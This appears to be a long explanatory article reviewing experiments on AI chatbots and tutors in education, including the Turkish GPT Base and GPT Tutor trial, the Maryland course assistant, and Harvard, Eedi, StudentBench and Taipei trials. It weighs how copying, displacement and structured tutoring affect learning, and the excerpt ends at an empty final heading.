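Koedinger and Aleven (2007) studied a similar problem in Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that follow a student's work step by step and offer hints. They asked how a program should balance giving and withholding information, and called this the assistance dilemma. Students have nothing left to work out if they get too much help, but they get stuck or waste time if they get too little. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out their view that neither side of the teaching debate will simply turn out to be right. The best amount of help depends on what the student is supposed to learn and what they already know, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

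Wood and Middleton (1975) studied how tutors helped young children assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mainly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it. Wood and Middleton called this approach "disastrous", according to VanLehn and colleagues (2007). The result may not count against written worked examples, because a long demonstration is hard for a small child to remember, and the child can't go back over it as a student can with a written solution.

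### When an AI's solution is a worked example

Suppose a beginner pastes the fence problem into a chatbot and gets the right equation, with every step explained. If the learner copies the equation into a homework sheet, they have used the reply only as an answer. They may not learn much more by reading it through and agreeing with each step, as the weaker physics students showed.

To use the same reply as a worked example, the learner could study the steps, close the chat and explain why the gate takes 10 off the total instead of removing a side. The learner should then solve a similar problem without help. For example, the daycare might have 300 feet of fence, a 10-foot gate in a side of length x and a 4-foot gate in a side of length y. The correct equation is 2x + 2y - 14 = 300. A learner who still believes that a gate removes a side would write x + y = 300, and anyone marking the answer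 would see the misconception.

The gains from examples can be limited to problems of the same structure, so a yard along a river would make a good third problem. The learner would have to see how the river differs from a gate.

In the experiments, researchers gave students the next problem, but in an ordinary chat the learner usually has to ask for it and may see no reason to once the homework is done.

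A learner who has tried the problem can include the attempt when asking an AI tutor for help. The tutor can then explain what is wrong with x + 2y = 500, for instance by working out how much fence a yard that fits that equation would need. This explanation is closer to the lessons in the productive-failure studies than one that gives only the correct method.

### Explanations that looked good and didn't help

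Even an accurate, well-written explanation may add nothing to what learners gain from practice. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find the single fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults into two roughly equal groups. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four leaves four whatever the result, while one that splits them one and seven will probably leave seven.

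The analysis included 144 adults. One group learned from practice problems with feedback. A second group also got explanations written by language models, and a third got short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits and for two other tasks that use the same idea: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

Language models used as judges had rated this kind of AI explanation above human-written templates from earlier teaching experiments, and the researchers had checked the chosen explanations for technical errors. Yet the planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on any task. With only 40 to 62 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

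The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who did best on their first test question. Among these stronger beginners, those given expert explanations scored 1.08 SD higher on the circuits than those who learned from practice alone, and 0.97 SD higher than those given AI explanations. The AI explanations again gave no advantage over practice alone. These results are exploratory and come from small subgroups selected by a single question, so the true benefit of the expert explanations is probably smaller.

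Ai and colleagues suspect that length was the problem. The experts had stuck to the rule for choosing a test, while the AI explanations were longer and more elaborate, and may have taken more effort to read than they saved. This fits cognitive load theory, but the experiment didn't vary length on its own. The theory also fits less well with the finding that the weaker beginners, who should have needed support most, didn't clearly benefit from the short explanations either. The AI explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer models may write better ones. Checking this would take another experiment with learners, because high ratings from AI judges didn't predict learning here.

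## What happens when the AI does the work

In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, people had to choose every test themselves, whatever explanation they had just read. A student doing homework beside an open chat window can avoid that kind of work by pasting in each fence problem and copying the equation, and the homework will be nearly perfect.

Suppose this student believes that a gate removes a whole side. Working alone, they would write the wrong equation, and a teacher could correct it. If the chatbot writes the equation, they hand in the right one, so nobody notices the false belief and they miss the practice. They may finish with a perfect practice score, still hold that belief, and leave out a side on a test without the chatbot.

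A copied solution is also a worked example, so students who read what they copy might do as well on the test as students who worked alone.

### The Turkish school trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on the same material.

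The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

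| Compared with textbook practice | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

These are percentages of the textbook group's grades, not percentage points. If the textbook group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, pupils with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor would have averaged 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam, no better than the textbook group.

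Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". Many of their messages simply asked for the answer. The pupils didn't seem to notice the harm to their learning. In a survey, those with GPT Base didn't report learning less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor tended to think, wrongly, that they had done better in the exam.

GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its large gain during practice didn't carry over to the exam. Because the exam came straight after practice, the trial can't show whether pupils who used GPT Base would have caught up a week later or fallen further behind.

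### How much of the loss came from errors?

When pupils asked GPT Base to solve these problems, GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The lower exam grades therefore have at least two possible explanations. Pupils may have missed out on practice by copying, or they may have learned wrong methods from the chatbot and used them in the exam.

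The comparison with GPT Tutor can't resolve this, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both withholding answers and having the correct ones. Either change could have removed the loss. To separate their effects, the trial would have needed a fourth group using a chatbot that gave answers freely and was always right.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something close to that missing group, though with adults. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants did a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group did the same problems without AI. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did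 three more problems alone.

The first two experiments used fractions, starting with problems like 5/6 - 1/3 and building up to ones with three steps. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments they saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. They knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

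| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In SD, the AI groups scored lower than the control groups by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42, or 23%, 8% and 15% of the control group's score. The assistant had the right answers, so errors on its part can't explain these losses. A loss of the size seen in Turkey therefore doesn't require a chatbot that gets things wrong. The ages, tasks and tests differ too much to subtract one result from the other, so whether GPT-4's mistakes added to the pupils' loss remains unknown.

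### Who dropped out of the first experiment

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone with the AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The control group therefore lost its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of theirs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

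By a rough calculation, the difference in dropout could explain all of the effect or only part of it. If the same proportion had left both groups, about 44 more people would have left the AI group. If none of those 44 solved a single test problem, removing them raises the AI group's solve rate from 57% to 75%, slightly above the control group's, which eliminates the effect. If they solved a third of the problems, the rate rises only to 64%, which leaves a gap of 10 points. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, so the first experiment alone is weak evidence.

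The second experiment was designed to fix this. Everyone began with three easy fraction problems and no AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the problems people had just seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups' screens changed. This time similar shares dropped out (11.7% with AI, 12.9% without). The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the effect was less than half as large as before, which is roughly what you'd expect if attrition had inflated the first result. Of the three figures, 0.20 SD is the safest.

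The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was only 3 points and wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.24). The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in skipping to a rise of 0.26 SD. The third experiment found a significant difference, but it was the smallest experiment of the three and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

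### Giving up and getting it wrong

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of the drop in solving comes from extra skipping. Even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping explains at most about half the gap in each of the three experiments. The rest is wrong answers. People who had used the AI answered roughly 23% of the problems wrong in the first experiment, compared with 15% in the control group. The figures were 19% and 16% in the second, and 16% and 10% in the third.

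The difference matters for a beginner because someone who skips a problem knows they haven't solved it, while someone who enters a wrong answer may not. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people how confident they were, so their results can't show whether losing practice leaves people with false beliefs or only with gaps in their knowledge. An assistant that gives only correct answers doesn't teach false rules, but it can leave a student's existing one uncorrected, as with the student who thinks a gate removes a side.

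Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why a few minutes with an assistant would make people give up sooner. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes ordinary effort feel worse, and people who don't work alone may never discover what they can manage. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test them. People may also have simply been annoyed at losing a tool that answered everything, whereas the control group in the second experiment lost only a list of solutions they'd already seen. That irritation might be gone by the next day, but nobody tested the participants again.

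### Asking for answers or hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The pretest scores in the column below are approximate because they are the final scores minus the reported changes.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved on pretest | Solved on final test | Skipped on final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
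| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no AI) | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, the results don't establish that asking for answers did the damage or that asking for hints was safe, though both may be true. Those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions, or in a greater hurry to finish and collect their $3.40, and would then have done worse on the last three problems anyway.

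The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems can't measure motivation well, and the table suggests that they missed something. People who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had no assistant, solved 77%. Neither group used AI, so AI can't have caused the difference. The most likely reason is that people who choose not to use available answers are unusually able or determined. People who choose to ask for hints probably differ from other users too. A causal answer would require assigning people at random to an assistant that gives only answers or one that gives only hints.

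### Programmers and a new library

Most adults already know fractions, so these experiments mostly show what happens to an existing skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone wrote two short programs with Trio. Half could also use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write a correct solution to both tasks.

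The programmers took a quiz immediately afterward, without AI. Those who had worked without the assistant averaged 67% and those who had used it averaged 50%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. That makes sense, because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

On average, the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Some people spent many minutes writing questions for it. Those who had it do the whole task finished quickly but learned little about Trio.

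Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average quiz scores were below 40% in three of them. In one, people had the assistant write everything. In another, they started with a question or two of their own and gradually let the assistant take over. In the third, they wrote code but kept sending it to the assistant to fix or check, and they were also slow.

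Average scores in the other three patterns were 65% or more, about the same as scores without AI. The largest of these groups, seven people, asked only about concepts, such as how Trio handles an error in one of several tasks, and did the coding and debugging themselves. They were the second fastest group, behind those who delegated everything. A few people asked for code and an explanation together. Two others had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood what the code did, which is close to studying a worked example and explaining it to oneself.

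Those last two programmers did take the answer, but what they did with it afterwards seems to have mattered more than who typed it. However, two people is a very small sample, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, as the fraction solvers did. The ones who asked about concepts may simply have been more curious or more experienced. The randomised comparison of 67% with 50% is firmer, though Liu and colleagues list its sample among the small ones in this field.

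### A course assistant that few students opened

In all of these studies, people worked on a task for an hour or two at most. In a university course, students decide throughout the term whether to use the assistant, and they also have lectures, readings and quizzes that they can work on or neglect. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in such courses at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. (This is Jing Liu, not the Grace Liu who led the fraction experiments.) The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from the sciences to the humanities.

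The university's "virtual study assistant" ran on GPT-4o and was built into the website where students found their course materials. When a student asked a question, the software looked up relevant passages in material the instructor had selected and gave them to the model to use in its reply. Instructors could leave the assistant in its default mode, which answered directly, or switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer.

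The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose at random which of them got the assistant. Fifteen instructors got it, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Students with access also viewed fewer course pages (0.37 SD), were active on the site on fewer days (0.51 SD) and participated much less in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes (0.90 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

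The loss in grades is less certain when the analysis includes similar courses as well as identical ones. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the same paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, puts that loss at 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These effects are enormous by the standards of education research, yet only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, a critique of the trial, education professor Bartanen (2026) points out that about 40% of those users had a single session and that one or two science and technology courses accounted for most of the use. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor mode switched on. Bartanen would expect an assistant that hardly anyone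 used to have no measurable effect, and thinks the trial paper's main claims are at best unsupported.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who opened it, their losses must have been large enough to pull down the average for everyone:

$$\text{loss per user} = \frac{\text{average loss}}{\text{share who used it}} = \frac{0.37\ \text{SD}}{0.15} \approx 2.5\ \text{SD}$$

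A loss of 2.5 SD in grades would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation gives a loss of 6 SD for online participation. Take-up may have been somewhat higher in the sections behind the 0.37 figure, but even if it were doubled, the losses would be 1.2 SD for grades and 3 SD for participation. Students can't plausibly have lost that much by asking a chatbot a few questions before an exam.

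The trial can still be useful, because random assignment can give a fair estimate of what happens when a university makes an assistant available, however few people use it. The effect would have to reach students in some way other than through using the assistant. Students might, for example, take an official chatbot on the course page as a sign that AI is acceptable and rely more on ChatGPT. Instructors might also have changed how they taught once they knew the assistant was there. Students in both groups already had other AI tools (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), so the trial never compared AI with no AI.

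The alternative is that the two sets of instructors differed for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Chance assigned 30 instructors, not 2,379 students, and students who share an instructor also share that person's marking and assignments. There were about 79 students per instructor. If differences between instructors account for a tenth of the variation in grades (an assumption, for illustration), the trial is only about as informative as one that randomised 270 students individually:

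$$\frac{2379}{1 + (79 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 270$$

The comparison within identical courses had even fewer instructors. It removes differences between subjects, but two people teaching the same course can mark differently. Online participation is especially likely to vary between instructors because it depends on the work they set. A weekly quiz makes students count as "active" if the lecturer runs it on the website, but not if they hand it out on paper.

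Differences between instructors seem at least as likely an explanation as a real effect on students who never used the tool. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens to students who learn from an AI tutor. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer that there were no clear findings, and the wider release is on hold.

### Copying and displacement

Even so, the Maryland trial raises a possibility that the shorter experiments couldn't test. An assistant might harm learning without doing any exercises for students, if they spend less time on other things that would have taught them more. This displacement differs from copying in what students lose and in how the loss shows up.

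When students copy from an AI, their practice scores rise and their unaided scores fall, and the gap between the two reveals the problem, as in Turkey. A student whose study has been displaced might ask the assistant what a lecture was about instead of watching it, or stop posting in the discussion forum, and their homework needn't improve. In the Maryland trial, the estimated effects on homework scores were zero or negative, which doesn't look like copying. The students' requests don't settle whether they were copying, because about 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, a category that could include both copying and honest study. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

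Either kind of loss can keep a misconception from being corrected. A student who thinks a gate removes a side never writes the wrong equation if they copy the answer. With displacement, they never take the quiz that would have exposed the mistake, or never ask the instructor who would have spotted it. Students at Maryland who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions, though they might have asked fewer anyway.

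The remedies also differ. Withholding answers makes copying harder, but it doesn't prevent displacement, since a student can spend an evening exchanging hints with a tutor and still not open the book. Displacement is harmful only if the lost activity was more useful than its replacement, so it does no harm when a student spends an hour solving problems with good feedback instead of rereading.

AI tutors don't always displace students' own work. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam from a textbook. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. If students had mainly used the tutor in place of reading, the restriction should have helped.

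Whether AI helps or hurts pupils may depend on the kind of assistant. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 secondary pupils to work with different chatbots. A generic chatbot reduced the share who completed their learning module by 5.0 percentage points, while one tailored to the curriculum raised it by 9.7. But being offered the tailored chatbot improved immediate test scores by only 0.06 SD, so it helped pupils finish the module much more than it helped them learn from it.

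## What structured AI tutors have achieved in trials

In several other trials, students who used an AI tutor learned more than a comparison group, or about as much as students with a human tutor. Most of these tutors were structured, meaning teachers or researchers had decided beforehand what students would work on and how the tutor should help. The gains ran from about 0.1 SD to more than 1 SD. A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better tutor, because the comparison groups ranged from an expertly taught class to people watching videos on an unrelated subject.

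### A physics course at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025; released in 2024 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*) reports the largest gain. The study involved 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course. One week, half the students learned about surface tension at home from an AI tutor while the other half had a lesson on it in class. The next week, the two halves swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. Because this crossover design gave every student both kinds of teaching, the result can't come from one half being better at physics.

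The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together, with experienced instructors helping them. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and covered the same material. The researchers included a full worked solution to every physics problem in its instructions, so the model didn't have to solve the problems itself, and told it to reveal only one step at a time.

Students took a short test after each lesson. The median score was 4.5 out of 5 with the tutor and about 3.5 after the class. Kestin and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Kelly Miller found this shocking because the course was already very well taught, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

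That effect is far larger than nearly all of those in Kraft's collection of education trials, probably in part because the test was short, closely matched to the lesson and taken straight afterwards. The two lessons also differed in more than the use of AI, since a student at home could spend ten minutes on a difficult step while a student in class had to keep up with everyone else. A third group, working at home on the same problems with written solutions and no AI, would have shown how much of the gain came from the tutor's replies.

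The researchers mainly recommend using such a tutor to introduce students to difficult material, which would leave class time for more advanced problems and group work.

### Maths tutoring with a teacher checking every message

Eedi is a maths website that many British secondary schools use in lessons. Its multiple-choice questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, each corresponding to a particular misconception. When a pupil picks a wrong answer, the software can therefore identify the likely misconception behind it.

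*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor on this site with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The tutor, LearnLM, is a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching. Whenever it tutored a pupil, it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to help the pupil find the mistake without revealing the answer.

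The researchers assigned 91 pupils to get a short written hint after a mistake and 74 to get a tutor in a chat window. For each tutoring session, the software randomly chose whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them. A human tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it.

| Share of pupils who got it right | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human review | Pure guessing |
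|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of lasting learning, because pupils answered immediately after getting help. The researchers call the second measure "misconception resolution", but pupils could often meet it by guessing. A guesser would have a one in three chance on the retry, since one option was already ruled out. Pupils who missed the retry got two tries at a new question on the same topic, which would give a guesser a one in two chance. Two-thirds of guessers would therefore count as having resolved their misconception.

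The third row is the trial's best test of learning, because pupils had to start a new topic without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from -1.4 to 12.4, so the human tutors may have been just as good. Its 10-point advantage over written hints is much more certain.

If the advantage over human tutors is real, LearnLM's persistence may explain it. LearnLM kept asking questions, while time-pressed human tutors tended to cut the pupil's thinking short, according to the summary of an interview with Eedi's Bibi Groot on the Mr Barton Maths podcast (*Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*).

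The human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with no edits or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. Of the edits they made, 44% changed the pace, usually because LearnLM was still asking questions when a pupil had understood or was losing patience. Without those edits, some pupils might have given up, so the trial can't show how well LearnLM would do unsupervised.

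The tutors also found only five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. The true number may be higher, because they checked only the messages they had edited or rewritten, and would have missed any error in a message they had approved without changes. The task was also unusually easy, since the model was given the pupil's mistake and its likely cause in advance.

Eedi's *AI in education 7* describes the trial as a small first study, not definitive proof. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second, much larger trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools and four conditions: fixed practice material and videos, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, and a supervised AI tutor with information about the individual pupil. Each pupil stays in one condition throughout, and the main outcome is an independent maths test called STAR. The trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI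 tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), gives 21 June as the end of tutoring. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have published them by early December.

Even good results would leave some questions open, because human tutors review every AI message. According to the registration, the trial also has only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI tutors. That would be a typical effect for an education programme, so if adding information about the pupil helps by that much, the trial could easily miss it.

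### An hour of preparation for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors with no human besides the student in the conversation. The study recruited 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, to prepare for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Each session covered either the maths or the verbal part. Participants took a 27-question test, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, had an hour of tutoring, and then took a second test with new questions and no help.

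Some participants worked with one of 13 AI tutors, which ran on models from several companies. Others had a human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched videos unrelated to the GRE. Both kinds of tutor were given the questions the student had missed. The AI tutors had fairly simple instructions and no prepared answers, and they wrote their own practice problems and answer keys.

People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and two extra questions out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than people with a human tutor.

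That small difference doesn't by itself show that AI and human tutors are equally good, because a study can miss a real difference. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test. They set a limit of 0.25 SD, which came to 4.09 points, and would call the two equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell inside it:

$$[-2.18,\ 1.03] \text{ lies within } [-4.09,\ 4.09]$$

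The AI tutors passed the equivalence test, but its 4-point limit was rather loose. Human tutoring beat the control group by only about 6.7 points, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The actual interval supports a stronger conclusion, that the AI tutors probably achieved at least two-thirds of the human tutors' benefit on average. They also passed for maths alone but not for verbal questions, where human tutors did better on average.

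The analysis accounted for students sharing tutors, which left just 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of independent information. This suggests that a few tutors taught a large share of the human sessions. If so, the trial shows that AI can match those tutors, but it is weaker evidence about human tutors in general.

The control group is a bigger limitation. Its members did no GRE practice during the hour, and Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group practising alone. An hour of GRE problems might improve scores with or without a tutor. In the maths sessions, students who solved more practice problems correctly also gained more. That fits with practice causing the gains, but stronger or more motivated students may have both solved more problems and improved more.

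The accuracy of the answer keys also matters for beginners. Students could dispute an answer that the AI tutor gave to a practice problem, and with GPT-5.4 mini they disputed about 11% of the maths answers, the highest rate for any tutor. Some of those students were surely wrong. But a student who doesn't know the material can also accept a wrong answer, and the dispute rate doesn't count those cases.

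### Choosing the next Python problem

The Harvard and GRE trials compared an AI tutor with something else. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave everyone the same AI tutor and varied only the order of the practice problems between groups. Their five-month trial involved pupils learning Python at ten high schools in Taipei. The analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 participants. The rest had dropped out, been flagged for cheating or followed a version of the course that wasn't comparable. Dropout rates were similar in both groups.

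GPT-4o drafted the problems, and teaching assistants checked them. The software could test submitted code, and the tutor had instructions not to give an answer until a pupil had made a substantial effort. Half the pupils worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem.

Older systems of this kind mostly track whether each answer is right or wrong. That works badly for programming, because beginners rarely get code right on the first attempt, often for trivial reasons such as a missing bracket. The new algorithm used a language model to judge how many serious attempts a pupil had needed and whether their questions to the tutor showed that they were trying to understand or just looking for the answer. From this it estimated the pupil's starting level, how fast they were learning and how far they could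 get. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result and gave the pupil its first problem. Once the pupil had solved it, the algorithm repeated the process.

Pupils who got problems in a personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on a final written exam, which they took in person without AI. The gain is modest but credible, because the comparison group had the same lessons and tutor, and the exam covered a whole course. It measures the benefit of choosing problems well, but not whether the tutor itself helped, since both groups had it. Chung and colleagues found signs that the gain came from pupils being more engaged.

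### After-school lessons in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, reports a trial in Edo State, Nigeria. Secondary pupils came to a computer room after school twice a week for six weeks to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant had no special answer key, but teachers structured the sessions by introducing a topic from the curriculum, giving pupils a prompt to start with and staying to help.

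At the end of the programme, pupils who had been offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher than those who hadn't on a paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the programme had taught pupils to use AI. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD, which is still large for a programme in ordinary schools.

The programme gave pupils 18 hours of additional English in 12 sessions of 90 minutes, with a teacher present. The control group had no extra lessons. The trial shows that the whole programme worked, but the same teachers might have achieved some or all of the gain with textbooks. The overall result is still useful to a school deciding whether to run such a programme, especially where few pupils can get individual help.

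### Two maths problems a week

The newest of these studies, which Barshay reported in November 2026, wasn't a randomised trial. During the 2025-26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems, and some never used the site.

About half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the end-of-year maths test than similar pupils who had used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate commissioned this and other studies to compare users of AI tools with similar non-users (*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test*, 2026). Even similar pupils may differ in how willing they are to do maths.

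The amount of practice makes it hard to believe that practice alone caused the difference. Goblins, the company, estimates that two problems a week take about five minutes. That is roughly two hours over 25 weeks, which seems very little for a measurable difference on a test of the whole year's maths. Many of these pupils did more than the minimum, but motivation or better-organised teachers could also explain much of the difference. The company nonetheless claims that two problems a week have as much effect as replacing a mediocre teacher with the best one in the district, and it puts that effect at 0.24 SD, more than double the reported difference.

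### Turning gains into months of schooling

Chung and colleagues describe their 0.15 SD as equivalent to 6 to 9 months of schooling "by some estimates". Such conversions divide the gain by the amount that pupils typically improve in a year:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{effect}}{\text{typical gain in a year}}$$

The Taipei gain of 0.15 SD equals 6 months of learning if students typically gain 0.30 SD in a year, or 9 months if they gain 0.20 SD. The conversion therefore depends as much on the assumed yearly gain as on the trial result, and researchers assume very different values. Accelerate equated the Goblins difference of 0.11 SD with about three months. At that rate, the Taipei gain would equal about four months.

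De Simone and colleagues equated the gain in Nigeria with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which assumes that pupils there typically gain about 0.2 SD a year or less. The same gain would equal fewer months of schooling in a place where pupils typically learn more each year.

The conversion is especially doubtful for Python, so the gain in SD is the better figure to use. Estimates of a typical year's progress come from subjects that pupils study at school all year, such as reading and maths, and there is no equivalent for Python. Both groups in Taipei also took the same five-month course, and it would be strange if changing the order of the exercises had added more than five months of learning. Angel Chung, who led the work, acknowledged that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate" (The Hechinger Report, *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, 2026).

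### What the successful tutors had in common

The five randomised trials gave students different kinds of support.

| Trial | Answers supplied to the tutor | Choice of problems | Time set aside | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Full worked solutions | Instructors | One lesson per topic | Solutions written in advance |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Explanation of the pupil's mistake | Eedi's sequence of topics | Maths lessons | Every message |
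| StudentBench | None | AI, based on earlier mistakes | One hour | None during tutoring |
| Python in Taipei | Automatic tests of pupils' code | Algorithm | Required homework | Problems checked in advance |
| English in Nigeria | None | Teachers | After-school sessions | Teacher in the room |

In every trial, students had a set time to work and a set task, and they didn't have to decide what to ask about. In Maryland, by contrast, students could open the assistant whenever they liked, and most never did. This structure is probably an important part of why the programmes in the trials worked, since beginners often don't know what they need to practise.

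Prepared answers were less common. They made sense at Harvard in 2023, when GPT-4 made frequent mistakes, as the Turkish trial showed. By 2026, models without prepared answers could teach GRE maths about as well as human tutors. But the GRE tests familiar school mathematics, and even when average scores rise, one wrong answer key can matter a lot to a student who can't spot the error.

These features aren't enough to guarantee a gain either. The guarded tutor in Turkey had correct solutions and a fixed time for practice, yet it didn't raise exam grades. One likely reason is that the textbook group had the same problems and practice time. The control groups in Nigeria and StudentBench had neither, so the gains measured in those trials include the effect of the extra practice. A two-year trial in Tennessee, *One Click Away*, found that pupils using the AI tutor Khanmigo gained about as much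 as pupils usually gain from practising on the same website without AI.

Only the Taipei trial isolated one of the features in the table, by changing how the software chose problems and nothing else. The evidence for the other features comes from comparing trials with different students, subjects and tests. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, concluded that tutors which guide students step by step look more promising than general assistants. That is plausible, but general models did well in StudentBench with little special instruction. The hour students spent there practising questions they had got wrong may have mattered more than exactly how the tutor behaved.

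### What the tests couldn't detect

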